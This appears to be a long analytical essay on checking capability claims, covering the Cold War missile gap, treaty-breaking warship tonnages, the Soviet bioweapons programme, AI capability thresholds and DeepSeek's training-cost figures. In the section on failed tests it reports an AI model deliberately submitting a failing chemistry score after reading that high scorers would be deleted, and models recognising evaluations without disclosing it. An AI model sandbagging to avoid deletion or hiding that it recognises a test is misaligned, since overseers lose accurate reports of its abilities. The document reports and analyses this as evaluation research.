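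Doubt can still hurt B, because some opportunists will gamble that it is unarmed and attack when proof of its weapons would have deterred them. Iraq's enemies made the opposite mistake in 2003, attacking partly because they thought it was armed.

The case against inspections depends on A being unable to make a credible promise not to attack an unarmed B. If B could trust that promise, inspectors could confirm that B was unarmed without endangering it. The model also leaves out prestige, which would give an armed B another reason to show its weapons. It therefore does not show that inspections usually backfire, but a government that demands them should consider what will protect the other side after the results are known.

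### How far this applies to AI

A state might keep its AI capabilities secret for much the same reasons. If its models are poor, uncertainty about them may protect it from a rival that would otherwise exploit its weakness. If they are very good at cyberattacks, a demonstration might convince others that the state is reckless and needs to be stopped. Its refusal to discuss its models would be weak evidence of how good they are.

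The deterrent effect is less predictable with AI, though, because people know roughly what a nuclear warhead does. A rival that sees a 20% chance of facing a warhead can judge what it stands to lose. With a secret AI model, it has to guess both whether the model exists and how much harm it could do. In the example above, if the opportunist expected to lose only 1 instead of 8, it would attack unless it thought B was more than 67% likely to be armed. If it expected to lose 48, a chance above 4% would stop it. The same rumour could therefore deter one government and leave another unmoved. It could also frighten a third into attacking early.

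Israel's bargain with the United States depended on visible restraint, such as not testing a bomb. The world would also notice if a nuclear weapon were used in a war. But a government can use an undeclared AI model every day to write software, analyse intelligence or look for security flaws, and outsiders may never find out. A promise not to test or announce such a model would do little to limit its use, and years without a visible incident would not show that it was unused.

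Outsiders also have less evidence for estimating a hidden AI capability than a hidden nuclear arsenal. A country's plutonium supply limits how many plutonium bombs it can build, though the true number may be well below that limit. Chips limit how much computing a country can do, but developers can get very different results from the same chips. Estimates of AI capability go out of date faster, too. The estimate of Israel's arsenal didn't change between 2021 and 2026, whereas an AI model can fall well down the rankings within months, as Kimi K3 did.

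In Baliga and Sjöström's model, inspectors can prove that a state is unarmed. No inspector could currently do that for AI, because it is so hard to prove that a capability is absent. A state with no dangerous models would therefore remain under some suspicion even if it opened all its data centres. That suspicion might protect it from an opportunist, but it would help little against a rival inclined to assume the worst.

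## Checking a boast: the bomber gap and the missile gap

A few years before the missile gap, many Americans had believed in a "bomber gap", a coming Soviet lead in long-range bombers. Both were false alarms. The United States has since declassified many of its intelligence estimates, so readers can compare what Soviet leaders claimed with what American analysts believed and what the Soviet Union actually had.

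### How ten bombers became 247

In 1953 an American military attaché saw a new Soviet jet bomber, later called the Bison, at an airfield near Moscow. The CIA (1992) writes in its official history of the U-2 spy plane that the Bison looked equivalent to the American B-52, which was only just going into production.

Two years later, observers saw up to ten Bisons flying together in rehearsals for the May Day parade. According to *Communist Parades as an Intelligence Target* (David, 2018), the US Air Force had expected only 50 to be in service by mid-1957. It combined the sighting with estimates of how many bombers Soviet factories could build, and then forecast 247 by the end of 1957.

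The better-known event was the Aviation Day display near Moscow on 3 July 1955. In the usual story, a handful of Bisons flew past the foreign attachés, circled out of sight and flew past again, so the attachés counted the same aircraft more than once. MiGFlug's *The M-4 Bison* (2026) presents this as fact, and Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) also treats the display as a bluff. But both are popular accounts written long afterwards. David says the Air Force based its forecast on the May Day rehearsals and its production estimates, so the trick isn't needed to explain the forecast.

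Even an honest flypast shows only that the aircraft in it exist. The CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957) lists ten Bisons over Red Square, which is consistent with a fleet of 20 or 200.

U-2 flights began to settle the question in 1956. According to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*, the flights photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases between 20 June and 10 July and found no Bisons at any of them. The Bisons could have been elsewhere, but further flights into 1957 confirmed that there were few. In mid-1960 American agencies thought the Soviet Union had about 135 heavy bombers and tankers of all types, little more than half the number of Bisons that the Air Force had forecast for 1957.

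When the CIA cut its Bison figures in November 1956, it could not reveal that the evidence came from the U-2, which made the correction hard to believe at first. Some members of Congress suspected that someone had inflated the old figures to get money for the Air Force, or lowered the new ones to save money.

### Khrushchev's claims and the American forecasts

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Khrushchev also boasted about how many missiles his country was making. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) quotes his February 1959 announcement that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June treated this as fact. In July a U-2 photographed the Soviet test range at Tyuratam. The range still had one launch pad, as in August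 1957, and two more were under construction.

The main American forecasts were National Intelligence Estimates, secret reports that the CIA prepared with the State Department and the armed services. An agency that disagreed could record its own figures. The table compares Soviet claims with the forecasts for mid-1961. The figures are for missiles on launchers, except that the 1957 estimate counted missiles.

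| Date | Soviet claim, or basis of the American forecast | Army and Navy | CIA | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1957 | Soviet news agency TASS: "it is now possible to send missiles to any part of the world" | | | |
| December 1957 | Early tests, Sputnik and rough estimates of production capacity | 500 (joint estimate) | 500 (joint estimate) | 500 (joint estimate) |
| February 1959 | Khrushchev: "mass production" of ICBMs | | | |
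| February 1960 | Output of one or two factories, and the force Soviet planners might want | About 140 | 140–200 | 185 |
| August 1960 | Indirect evidence and arguments about Soviet strategy | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| June 1961 | Partial satellite coverage | "A few" | 50–100 | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | Wider satellite coverage, missile tests and secret sources | 10–25 | 10–25 | About 50 |
| **Later known number** | Analysis of the whole programme in the 1960s | **4** | **4** | **4** |

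The CIA's U-2 history quotes the TASS announcement. The December 1957 estimate that the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 comes from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the agencies' figures from August 1960.

Even the September 1961 estimate was too high. The declassified text, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), gives a range of 10–25 Soviet ICBM launchers. Analysts later settled on four, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* repeats a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former presidential adviser on nuclear weapons, that the 1961 estimate itself counted exactly four ICBMs.

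### What factories could build and what they built

Analysts had no direct evidence of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union was making. Parkinson and Potter explain that the low end of the February 1960 forecast matched the output of one factory, and the high end matched the output of two. The forecast was an estimate of how many missiles Soviet industry could build if its leaders chose to build as many as possible.

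Analysts also tried to work out how many missiles Soviet leaders would want. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* calculates that, in mid-1961, 400–500 missiles on launchers would almost certainly let the Soviet Union severely damage American bomber bases. The analysts saw no sign of the crash programme that a force that large would need, so they forecast a smaller force. The Air Force agreed on the figures for 1961 but thought the Soviet Union was seeking "decisive military superiority". It therefore forecast 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963, while the others expected 350–450 and the true number was 91.

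The missile worked well in tests but was a poor weapon. Its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long, and each launch site needed enormous support facilities. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had probably decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile. Testing could continue anyway because the same rocket launched Soviet spacecraft, but at the time analysts took the continued tests as a sign that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile widely.

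Anyone checking such a claim should therefore estimate separately how many weapons a country could build, how many it has built and how many are ready to use. Evidence for one of these numbers is often weak evidence for the next.

The Eisenhower administration tried to separate Soviet capabilities from Soviet intentions. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, said the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap, because analysts were now estimating what the Soviets intended to do and not what they could do. Senators demanded to know why the basis for the estimates had changed, and they questioned Allen Dulles, the CIA director, so aggressively that he left angry. The new approach was better in principle, but analysts knew very little about Soviet intentions either.

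### What a large missile force would have looked like

A more useful approach was to ask what analysts would see if the boast were true, and then look for it. A panel of outside experts did this with missile tests. In November 1958, after ten tests at Tyuratam, it expected another 20 to 30 by the following July. By August 1959 there had been only 15 more, so the panel concluded that the Soviet programme was "deliberate" and not a crash effort.

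Construction should have been even harder to hide. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on missile production, used American experience to estimate that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Analysts found no trace of activity on that scale. In April 1960 a group from several agencies reviewed about 95 suspected launch areas, mostly from an Air Force list. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam and rated four others as possible.

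The weight this absence of evidence deserved depended on how much of the country analysts could see. U-2s had photographed about 15% of the Soviet Union by 1960, but most of the flights took place before any large deployment could have begun. After Soviet protests, Eisenhower stopped the overflights for 16 months, starting in March 1958.

Suppose the Soviet Union had 144 launchers in 18 complexes of eight, scattered at random over the likely areas. If recent photographs covered 5% of those areas (an invented figure), they would have a 40% chance of missing every complex. By September 1961, American analysts thought they had good coverage of more than half of the likely areas. At 50% coverage, they should have found about nine of the 18 complexes, with only a 5% chance of finding five or fewer. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, some unfinished. Soviet planners did not choose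 sites at random, so the true odds were different, but finding few or no complexes was much stronger evidence against a large force in 1961 than in 1959.

The agencies disagreed about this at the time. Most thought that a lack of firm evidence of deployment was not evidence that there was none. In the State Department's August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the Army objected that much of the direct evidence was negative and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Army was right, although its own forecast was still far too high.

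### Who gained from each estimate

Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* that each military service expected the forecasts to affect its share of the defence budget. The Air Force, which ran the bombers and land-based ICBMs, stood to gain most from a large Soviet missile force, and it usually gave the highest figures. Overstating a rival's capability is called threat inflation, and it often comes from the listener's own side. The Air Force was also slow to share its evidence. It briefed the other agencies on suspected Soviet launch sites in early 1960, but the group reviewing the sites had to demand the supporting material.

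The Army and Navy also had an interest in the estimates, because money spent on Air Force missiles could not go to them. In February 1960 the Army also gave the lowest forecast for Soviet heavy bombers, 75 by mid-1963, while the Air Force gave the highest, 200. When an agency's estimates lean the same way on several questions, its interests are a likely explanation, though a consistent view of Soviet aims could have the same effect.

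Senators John F. Kennedy, Lyndon Johnson and Stuart Symington could use the missile gap against Eisenhower, who had a reason to play it down because he wanted to limit deficits. Eisenhower was right, so a listener who dismissed what he said because of that motive would have been mistaken.

Budget interests do not explain most of the original error. In August 1960, the Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 was four times as high as the Army and Navy's, but even the Army and Navy's was more than 12 times too high. All the agencies lacked evidence and relied on similar assumptions instead. Interests seem to have mattered more in the longer forecasts. For mid-1963, the Army and Navy expected 200 launchers, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700, but the actual number was 91.

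Much of this history also comes from the CIA or its former staff, who have a reason to blame the Air Force. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". The CIA's role in military intelligence grew after the episode, partly because its analysis had helped correct the error.

### What corrected the error

The first successful American spy satellite, part of the Corona programme, returned its film in August 1960. According to Bird and Bird, it produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 successful U-2 flights together. The pictures were less sharp, but analysts could now check suspected sites across much of the country, and many turned out to have no missiles.

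In October 1960 a new Soviet missile exploded at Tyuratam, killing the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow said he had died in an air crash. American analysts worked out what had happened from unusual flights into the area and reports from secret sources. Launches in early 1961 confirmed that the Soviet Union was testing a different missile, so it was less likely to build hundreds of the old one.

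Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, was meanwhile passing secrets to the CIA and the British. In a report of May 1961 he called the missile gap a hoax and said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge programme that hardly existed. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. His word alone was not enough, and in June the CIA still estimated 50–100 launchers. His claims were more credible because the photographs and missile tests, which he did not control, supported them.

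The September 1961 estimate was also better because it was based on the construction of launch complexes. For the low end of the mid-1963 forecast, analysts assumed that the Soviet Union already had about ten launchers and would complete eight new complexes. At eight launchers per complex, that makes 74. For the high end, they assumed 25 existing launchers and 12 new complexes, which makes 121. They rounded the range to 75–125, while the Air Force still forecast about 250. The true number, 91, fell inside the estimate's range.

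### What exposure did to Soviet policy

The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the claim of a missile gap, published the September estimate's main finding within four days of its completion. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, gave the official American position in a speech on 21 October 1961. He said that even after a surprise attack, the United States could strike back at least as hard as the Soviet Union could strike first.

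Khrushchev could no longer expect Washington to believe his boasts, and some historians think this helped cause the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The Soviet Union had few ICBMs, but by the September estimate it had 250–300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. Similar missiles could reach the United States from Cuba, so sending them there was a quick way to make up for the shortage of ICBMs.

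The argument is plausible, but the speech may not have been the cause. Soviet leaders already knew how few ICBMs they had. Khrushchev also said he wanted to protect Cuba from an American invasion, and he resented American missiles in Turkey. Exposure did not start the Soviet ICBM build-up either, since work on the second generation of missiles had probably begun in about 1958.

If exposing the bluff did contribute to the crisis, it matters what a government does when it discovers that a rival is bluffing. The government can correct its own plans privately. Announcing the discovery may reassure allies and voters, but it also gives the rival a reason to acquire the capability it was pretending to have.

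### Was it prudent to guess high?

Some of the estimators thought they had to give figures. In a draft briefing of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that produced the estimates, admitted that the evidence on missile production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". He would have preferred to give no numbers, but the ICBM was the one threat against which the United States had no defence, and defence planners needed figures. American bombers sat at unprotected bases, and underestimating the Soviet force could have left them open to a surprise attack.

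This has some merit. Suppose that underestimating a rival's force by one missile does four times as much harm as overestimating it by one. A planner should then prepare for a number of missiles that has an 80% chance of being high enough, since 4/(4 + 1) is 80%. That number may be far above the best estimate.

However, the planner can only find that number if the analysts report the low possibilities honestly too. The February 1960 range for mid-1961 began at 140 missiles, 35 times the true figure. A planner might be prudent to prepare for 200 missiles, but that doesn't justify an estimate that leaves out the possibility of ten. It is also better to add the safety margin once, openly, than to let analysts, military services and planners each add their own.

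The right margin also depends on the decision. Keeping some bombers in the air would protect them against a surprise attack whether the Soviet Union had 20 missiles or 200, so a high estimate does little harm to that decision. It does more harm when a government is deciding how many missiles to build. According to the popular history by Gresham, the head of the Air Force's Strategic Air Command pressed for 10,000 Minuteman missiles, about ten times as many as the United States eventually built. The article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the arms race also brought forward the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

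Later in the 1960s, the forecasts went wrong in the other direction. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says that American analysts tended to underestimate future Soviet forces because they did not realise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the United States. An analyst who had learned from the missile gap to cut every forecast of Soviet strength would have made these underestimates worse.

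## Checking a claim to be weak or within limits

American analysts exposed Khrushchev's boasts by looking for missile sites that should have existed and didn't. A claim to be weak is harder to check, because a speaker can demonstrate a strength but not the lack of one. Even a listener who searches thoroughly and finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place or set the wrong test.

### Why a failed test proves so little

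An AI model that completes a task once can do it at least sometimes, but a model that fails repeatedly may still be able to do it. Suppose testers ask a model to break into a practice computer network 100 times, and it fails every time. A model that succeeds 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so the testers can't confidently rule out a success rate of nearly 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 95% chance of getting in at least once. After 1,000 failures, the testers could confidently rule out success rates above about 0.3%, but only for the tools, instructions and time they allowed.

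Test conditions can change a model's score substantially. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it reported two scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The model solved 72.7% with a single attempt at each problem, and 80.2% when Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke existing tests and used another model to pick the best of the rest. If a rule had imposed extra duties at 75%, Anthropic could have reported the same model as above or below the threshold without giving a false number.

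More effort may not help if the model itself holds back. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test that OpenAI and Apollo Research gave to OpenAI's o3 model in 2025. According to a hidden note, high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. The test shows that a model can underperform on purpose, but because the set-up was artificial, it doesn't show how often models do so.

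Much of what researchers know about such behaviour comes from reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but this may become less useful. According to O'Brien, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily underperform on it, but a tester who relies on the model to mention the test will miss most cases.

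A low score is stronger evidence that a model is weak if the testers tried hard to get a high one. The listener should ask whether the testers had the final version, whether they trained it further on the task, and how many attempts they allowed. The result is also more credible if the testers wanted a high score. For example, a team that earns a bonus for finding a dangerous capability is more convincing when it finds none than a team whose employer hopes to release the model soon.

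### Warships that weighed more than their owners said

Navies between the world wars faced an easier version of this problem, because foreigners could see the ships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and cruisers to 10,000, and the London Naval Treaty of 1930 also capped Japan's total cruiser tonnage. The limits applied to "standard displacement", the weight of a fully equipped ship with crew and ammunition but no fuel or reserve boiler water. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, points out that no ship was ever in this condition. An observer who estimated a ship's weight at sea would have to subtract the fuel and reserve water before comparing it with the declared figure.

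Japan declared its new *Mogami*-class cruisers at 8,500 tons. Total tonnage was capped, so a lower figure for each ship left room for more ships. When naval intelligence briefed the head of British warship design on the Japanese figure in 1935, he said the Japanese must be "building their ships out of cardboard or lying". The design weight was actually 9,500 tons, and the ships displaced 11,169 tons on trials, though that would have included some fuel.

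He was partly right on both counts. The designers had tried to put too much on a light hull. The ships were unstable and their welds cracked during gunnery trials, so Japan had to add bulges to the hulls, which made them heavier still. Some of the extra weight therefore came from an engineering failure. But the design weight already differed from the declared weight by 1,000 tons before any of this happened.

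Japan had also designed the ships so that it could later replace their 6.1-inch guns, the type allowed on light cruisers, with 8-inch ones. It began doing so in 1939, after leaving the treaty system. An inspector who checked the original guns would have correctly reported that they complied, but would have missed how quickly Japan could turn the ships into heavy cruisers.

The Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), an American identification card, lists the ships' displacement as 8,500 tons "official" and 14,000 "estimated". The US Navy had by then stopped relying on the Japanese figure. Its estimate was not far off, since the rebuilt ships displaced over 13,000 tons. But comparing that estimate with Japan's original declaration would exaggerate the lie, because the estimate included weight added by years of later alterations.

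Germany signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 and another in 1937, in which it accepted the 35,000-ton limit on battleships. An internal German memorandum in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938) lists the ships' true sizes beside the figures meant for Britain.

| Ship | Declared tons | True tons | Excess over declared figure |
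|---|---|---|---|
| *Mogami* | 8,500 | 9,500 (design) | 12% |
| *Scharnhorst* | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
| *Bismarck* | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |
| Planned "H" battleship | 43,000, 45,000 or 46,850 | 56,200 | 20–31% |

The memorandum lists three figures that Germany could declare for the "H" battleship. One naval office advised against declaring a higher figure than Britain, the Soviet Union or Japan was likely to announce soon, so that nobody could blame Germany for an arms race.

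Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the German navy, admitted the breach at his trial in 1946. The Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* reproduces his defence that the ships grew during construction. He said German designers had not built heavy warships for many years and kept adding internal walls to make the ships harder to sink. The navy had reported only the original design. When the British prosecutor asked why Germany had not told Britain that the ships had come out heavier, Raeder replied, "I cannot tell you that today." Growth during construction may explain some of the excess weight in *Scharnhorst* and *Bismarck*, but not why the navy was choosing false figures for a ship it had not started building.

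A heavier ship sits deeper in the water, so a state that understates a ship's weight must also understate its draught, the depth of the hull below the waterline. Germany declared a draught of 7.90 metres for *Bismarck* when the true figure was 8.69. According to Weapons and Warfare, an unsigned online history, Britain's chief warship designer concluded from the broad beam and shallow draught that Germany meant to use the ship in the Baltic against the Soviet Union. The false draught thus made the ship look less threatening to Britain, but it was also easier to detect than the false weight. After the launch, a British diplomat in Hamburg reported that *Bismarck* was "drawing a good deal more than she should".

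By early 1937, some British naval intelligence officers suspected that the Germans were lying. Weapons and Warfare attributes the lack of action partly to appeasement and partly to money, since a government that disbelieved the figure would have had to confront Germany or build bigger ships. This is a weak source for what ministers were thinking, but the incentive is plausible. The British could avoid an expensive quarrel by believing that Germany was keeping its word, much as some Americans gained from believing in a Soviet lead during the missile gap.

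In June 1938 a new protocol raised the limit for battleships to 45,000 tons. This made *Bismarck*'s true weight legal, yet the British didn't learn it until after the war. Germany had another reason to keep it secret, because the false figure hid the ship's strength from a likely enemy. A listener therefore shouldn't assume that a speaker will correct an understatement once the rule behind it no longer applies.

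Observers can also overcorrect. After *Bismarck* sank in May 1941, a British officer told the Daily Express (1941) that she looked nearer 50,000 tons than the claimed 35,000. His estimate was close to her displacement when loaded for battle, which NavWeaps, a naval reference site, puts at 50,129 tons. But the treaty limited standard displacement, which left out some of that weight, and hers was 41,673 tons. The claim was therefore about 6,700 tons too low, less than half the 15,000 tons that his estimate implied.

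### A weapons programme inside a drug industry

A biological weapons programme is harder to see than a battleship. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and in 1974 created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian agency that became the centre of its secret programme. Biopreparat employed 30,000–40,000 people and included five large military-focused institutes and five production plants with possible civilian uses. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a plant that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons.

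The Soviet government denied having an offensive programme. In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. People do catch anthrax that way, and some Western scientists found the explanation credible. One of them, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, later led a team that interviewed families in the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. The team published its results in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak.

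In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain and revealed that the programme was about ten times as large as Western intelligence had thought. Kanatjan Alibekov, the first deputy director of Biopreparat, confirmed this after moving to the United States in 1992. Defectors can gain by making their secrets sound important, and these two accounts were not fully independent because both men had worked for the same organisation, but both had first-hand knowledge of the programme.

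President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had continued in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. Russia's declaration to the United Nations that year acknowledged offensive work from 1946 until March 1992. Britain and the United States thought the declaration incomplete. The three governments agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years and Western visitors never got into the Russian military laboratories. An admission that a programme existed therefore does not reliably show how large it was or whether all of it has stopped. Iraq's gradual admissions in the 1990s left inspectors with the same difficulty.

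The history also gives reason for caution about relying on insiders. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their six ways to verify an AI agreement. They consider whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use but doubt how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees, yet it took 15 years for a defector to reveal its scale, and a secret AI project might need far fewer people. On the other hand, most employees of an American AI company can leave the country or speak to a journalist more easily than Soviet scientists could.

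### How thresholds reward low readings

AI developers now face several capability thresholds, some in law and others in their own policies. The laws mostly use computing power as a stand-in for capability because it is easier to measure.

| Threshold | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act, for general-purpose models since August 2025 | More than 10²⁵ calculations in training | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks |
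| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ calculations, with heavier duties if annual revenue is above $500 million | Public reports on new models and, for the larger companies, a published safety framework |
| Policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Mainly tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks | Stronger safeguards, closer monitoring or limits on release |

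A developer can keep a model's test scores below a capability threshold without reporting a false number. The simplest way is to elicit the model's abilities weakly, for example by giving it only a few attempts, poor tools and no extra training. The developer can also test an early version and then improve the model before release. Either can happen innocently, since good testers are scarce and the final version may not exist until days before launch. The best check is to repeat the tests on the released model with more effort, but O’Brien argues that outside testers currently lack the time and access to do this rigorously.

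A developer can also claim that a model is within limits by interpreting a policy's terms narrowly. If a policy covers models that can carry out a cyberattack "autonomously", for example, the developer could decide that a model needing one human instruction halfway through doesn't qualify. OpenAI's decision that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model also depended on a definition.

A compute limit leaves less room for interpretation, but a developer can train just below it. A developer can also use a large model to produce training data for a smaller one, which then performs better than its own training compute would suggest. The smaller model's compute total therefore depends on whether the rule counts the compute used to produce that data. Baker and colleagues add that even a perfectly verified limit may not address the danger. An inspector could prove that a developer trained a model with fewer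 than a set number of operations, but someone would still have to show that models below that number are safe.

No public evidence shows that an AI developer has deliberately understated a model's capabilities to stay below a threshold. People sometimes have something like the o3 test in mind, but there it was the model that underperformed, and its developer helped expose this. The lack of a proven case is only mildly reassuring, because proving intent would probably require internal messages or an insider's account, and most of these thresholds are too new for many such disputes to have become public.

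Two releases in 2025 suggest that developers don't always choose the lower estimate of a model's capabilities. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards of its "AI Safety Level 3", although it had not established that the model required them. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability as a precaution, without definite proof that it had crossed that threshold. Such declarations can be good publicity, but they also bring restrictions that a developer determined to avoid its own rules could have escaped.

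### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

A developer can also understate what it used to build a model. The best-known example is DeepSeek's claim about V3, the model it released in December 2024 and used as the basis for R1. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about 57 days with 2,048 chips. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.576 million.

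The technical report said that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which would be about $61 million for 2,048 H800s at an assumed price of $30,000 each. Many people still compared the $5.6 million with the entire AI budgets of American companies. Much of the error was theirs, since DeepSeek had disclosed the main exclusions.

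The narrower claim about the final training run is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to process each token, and DeepSeek said it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb estimates the calculations by multiplying the two figures together and then by six:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

If the total is spread over the reported hours, each chip ran at about a third of its rated speed for ordinary 16-bit calculations, which is realistic. Outsiders can confirm the 37 billion figure from the published weights, but they have to trust DeepSeek about the number of tokens. The total is about a third of the European threshold, so a false figure could have helped DeepSeek legally as well as commercially, but nothing in the calculation suggests that this one was false.

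In September 2025 DeepSeek published more details in *Nature*. Turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000 and used 512 H800 chips. DeepSeek also acknowledged that it owned A100 chips, an older Nvidia type, and had used them in preparatory work. These details were consistent with the original figure, but they confirmed that the final runs were only part of the effort.

The dispute over DeepSeek's total stock of chips is harder to settle. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, said without offering proof that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, a more powerful type that the United States had barred from sale to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but it was counting the whole family that includes the H100, H800 and H20. Nvidia had designed the H800 and H20 to comply with the export rules in force when it introduced them,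 so DeepSeek could have acquired a similar total with much less smuggling. SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

American officials have since made more serious accusations. In June 2025 one told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s despite the controls. Nvidia said that, according to its information, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 another official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were also banned from sale to China, but did not explain how the government got this information. Officials who want tighter controls gain from such reports, Nvidia gains from denying them, and DeepSeek would have reason to hide any banned chips. We can't tell who is right from their motives or from the quality of the models.

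If DeepSeek did understate its chips, it may have made its hardware look weaker and its engineers more skilful. For a given level of performance, halving the reported computing doubles the apparent efficiency. The same false figure could reassure officials who enforce the export controls and also impress customers and recruits.

A developer's training figure is best compared with the same kind of figure for a similar model. Meta reported 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, an openly published model of roughly similar ability from July 2024. That is about 11 times as many as DeepSeek reported for V3, and both figures cover training alone. If DeepSeek had really used twice the hours it reported, Meta's total would still be about five and a half times as high, which would still be impressive for DeepSeek. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that Claude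 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. He was a competitor who favoured export controls, so he had a reason to play down DeepSeek's achievement, but his figure was the right kind to compare because it was also a training cost.

A listener in early 2025 should therefore have assumed that DeepSeek's total resources were many times larger than $5.6 million, and that its engineers were not as far ahead as the headlines implied. They did not need to discount the model's performance, because its weights were public and outsiders could test it.

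## Correcting official statistics from secretive states

Governments also make capability claims through official statistics, and outsiders may have little other evidence. Western economists had this problem with the Soviet Union for about 60 years. They distrusted its figures but used them anyway, after working out which ones officials were most likely to have falsified.

### Why the output figures were usable

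Soviet planners told factories what to make and where to send it, so they needed to know roughly how much steel, coal and cement the country produced. If they had invented the steel figure, tractor factories would have run out of steel. An economist interviewed in The Russian Reader's *Russia's Economic Performance* gives this reason for treating Soviet figures in tons or units as more or less reliable while distrusting figures in roubles.

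The Soviet archives later supported this view. According to the Hoover Institution, Soviet leaders generally did not keep one set of numbers for publication and a true set for themselves. When they wanted to hide something, they usually published part of the truth or nothing. The exceptions included the disastrous harvest of 1932, the population in 1937 after famine and terror, and military spending.

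Managers could still deceive the planners. They earned bonuses for meeting output targets, so some reported goods they had not made, a crime that Russians called *pripiski*. They usually needed accomplices, because a buyer who signed for 105 tractors and received 100 would be five short. A government that believes such reports can publish a false figure in good faith. Managers could also meet a target legally by making goods that nobody wanted. Harrison (2002), in *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, treats Soviet production statistics as a strong example of Goodhart's law, which holds that an indicator becomes distorted once someone uses it to control behaviour.

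Economists could sometimes check an official figure against physical conditions such as soil and climate. In the 1950s the Soviet Union ploughed up huge areas of grassland under its "New Lands" programme, and the first harvests were good. CIA analysts compared the soil and climate there with those of Canada's wheat belt and looked at 16 years of yields in similar Soviet regions. They concluded in 1957 that average yields would be little more than half what official statements implied, according to Noren in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*.

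### How true quantities can give misleading growth

To calculate a country's total output, statisticians have to add tons of steel to pairs of shoes. They do this by multiplying each quantity by a price. To measure growth, they use the same prices for both years, so that inflation doesn't look like extra production.

Until 1950 the Soviet Union measured national income in what it called the unchanged prices of 1926/27, and on that basis it claimed that its 1950 income was 17 times the 1913 level. Nove (1990), in *Has Soviet Growth Ceased?*, recalled that such claims looked exaggerated, though nobody doubted that growth had been impressive.

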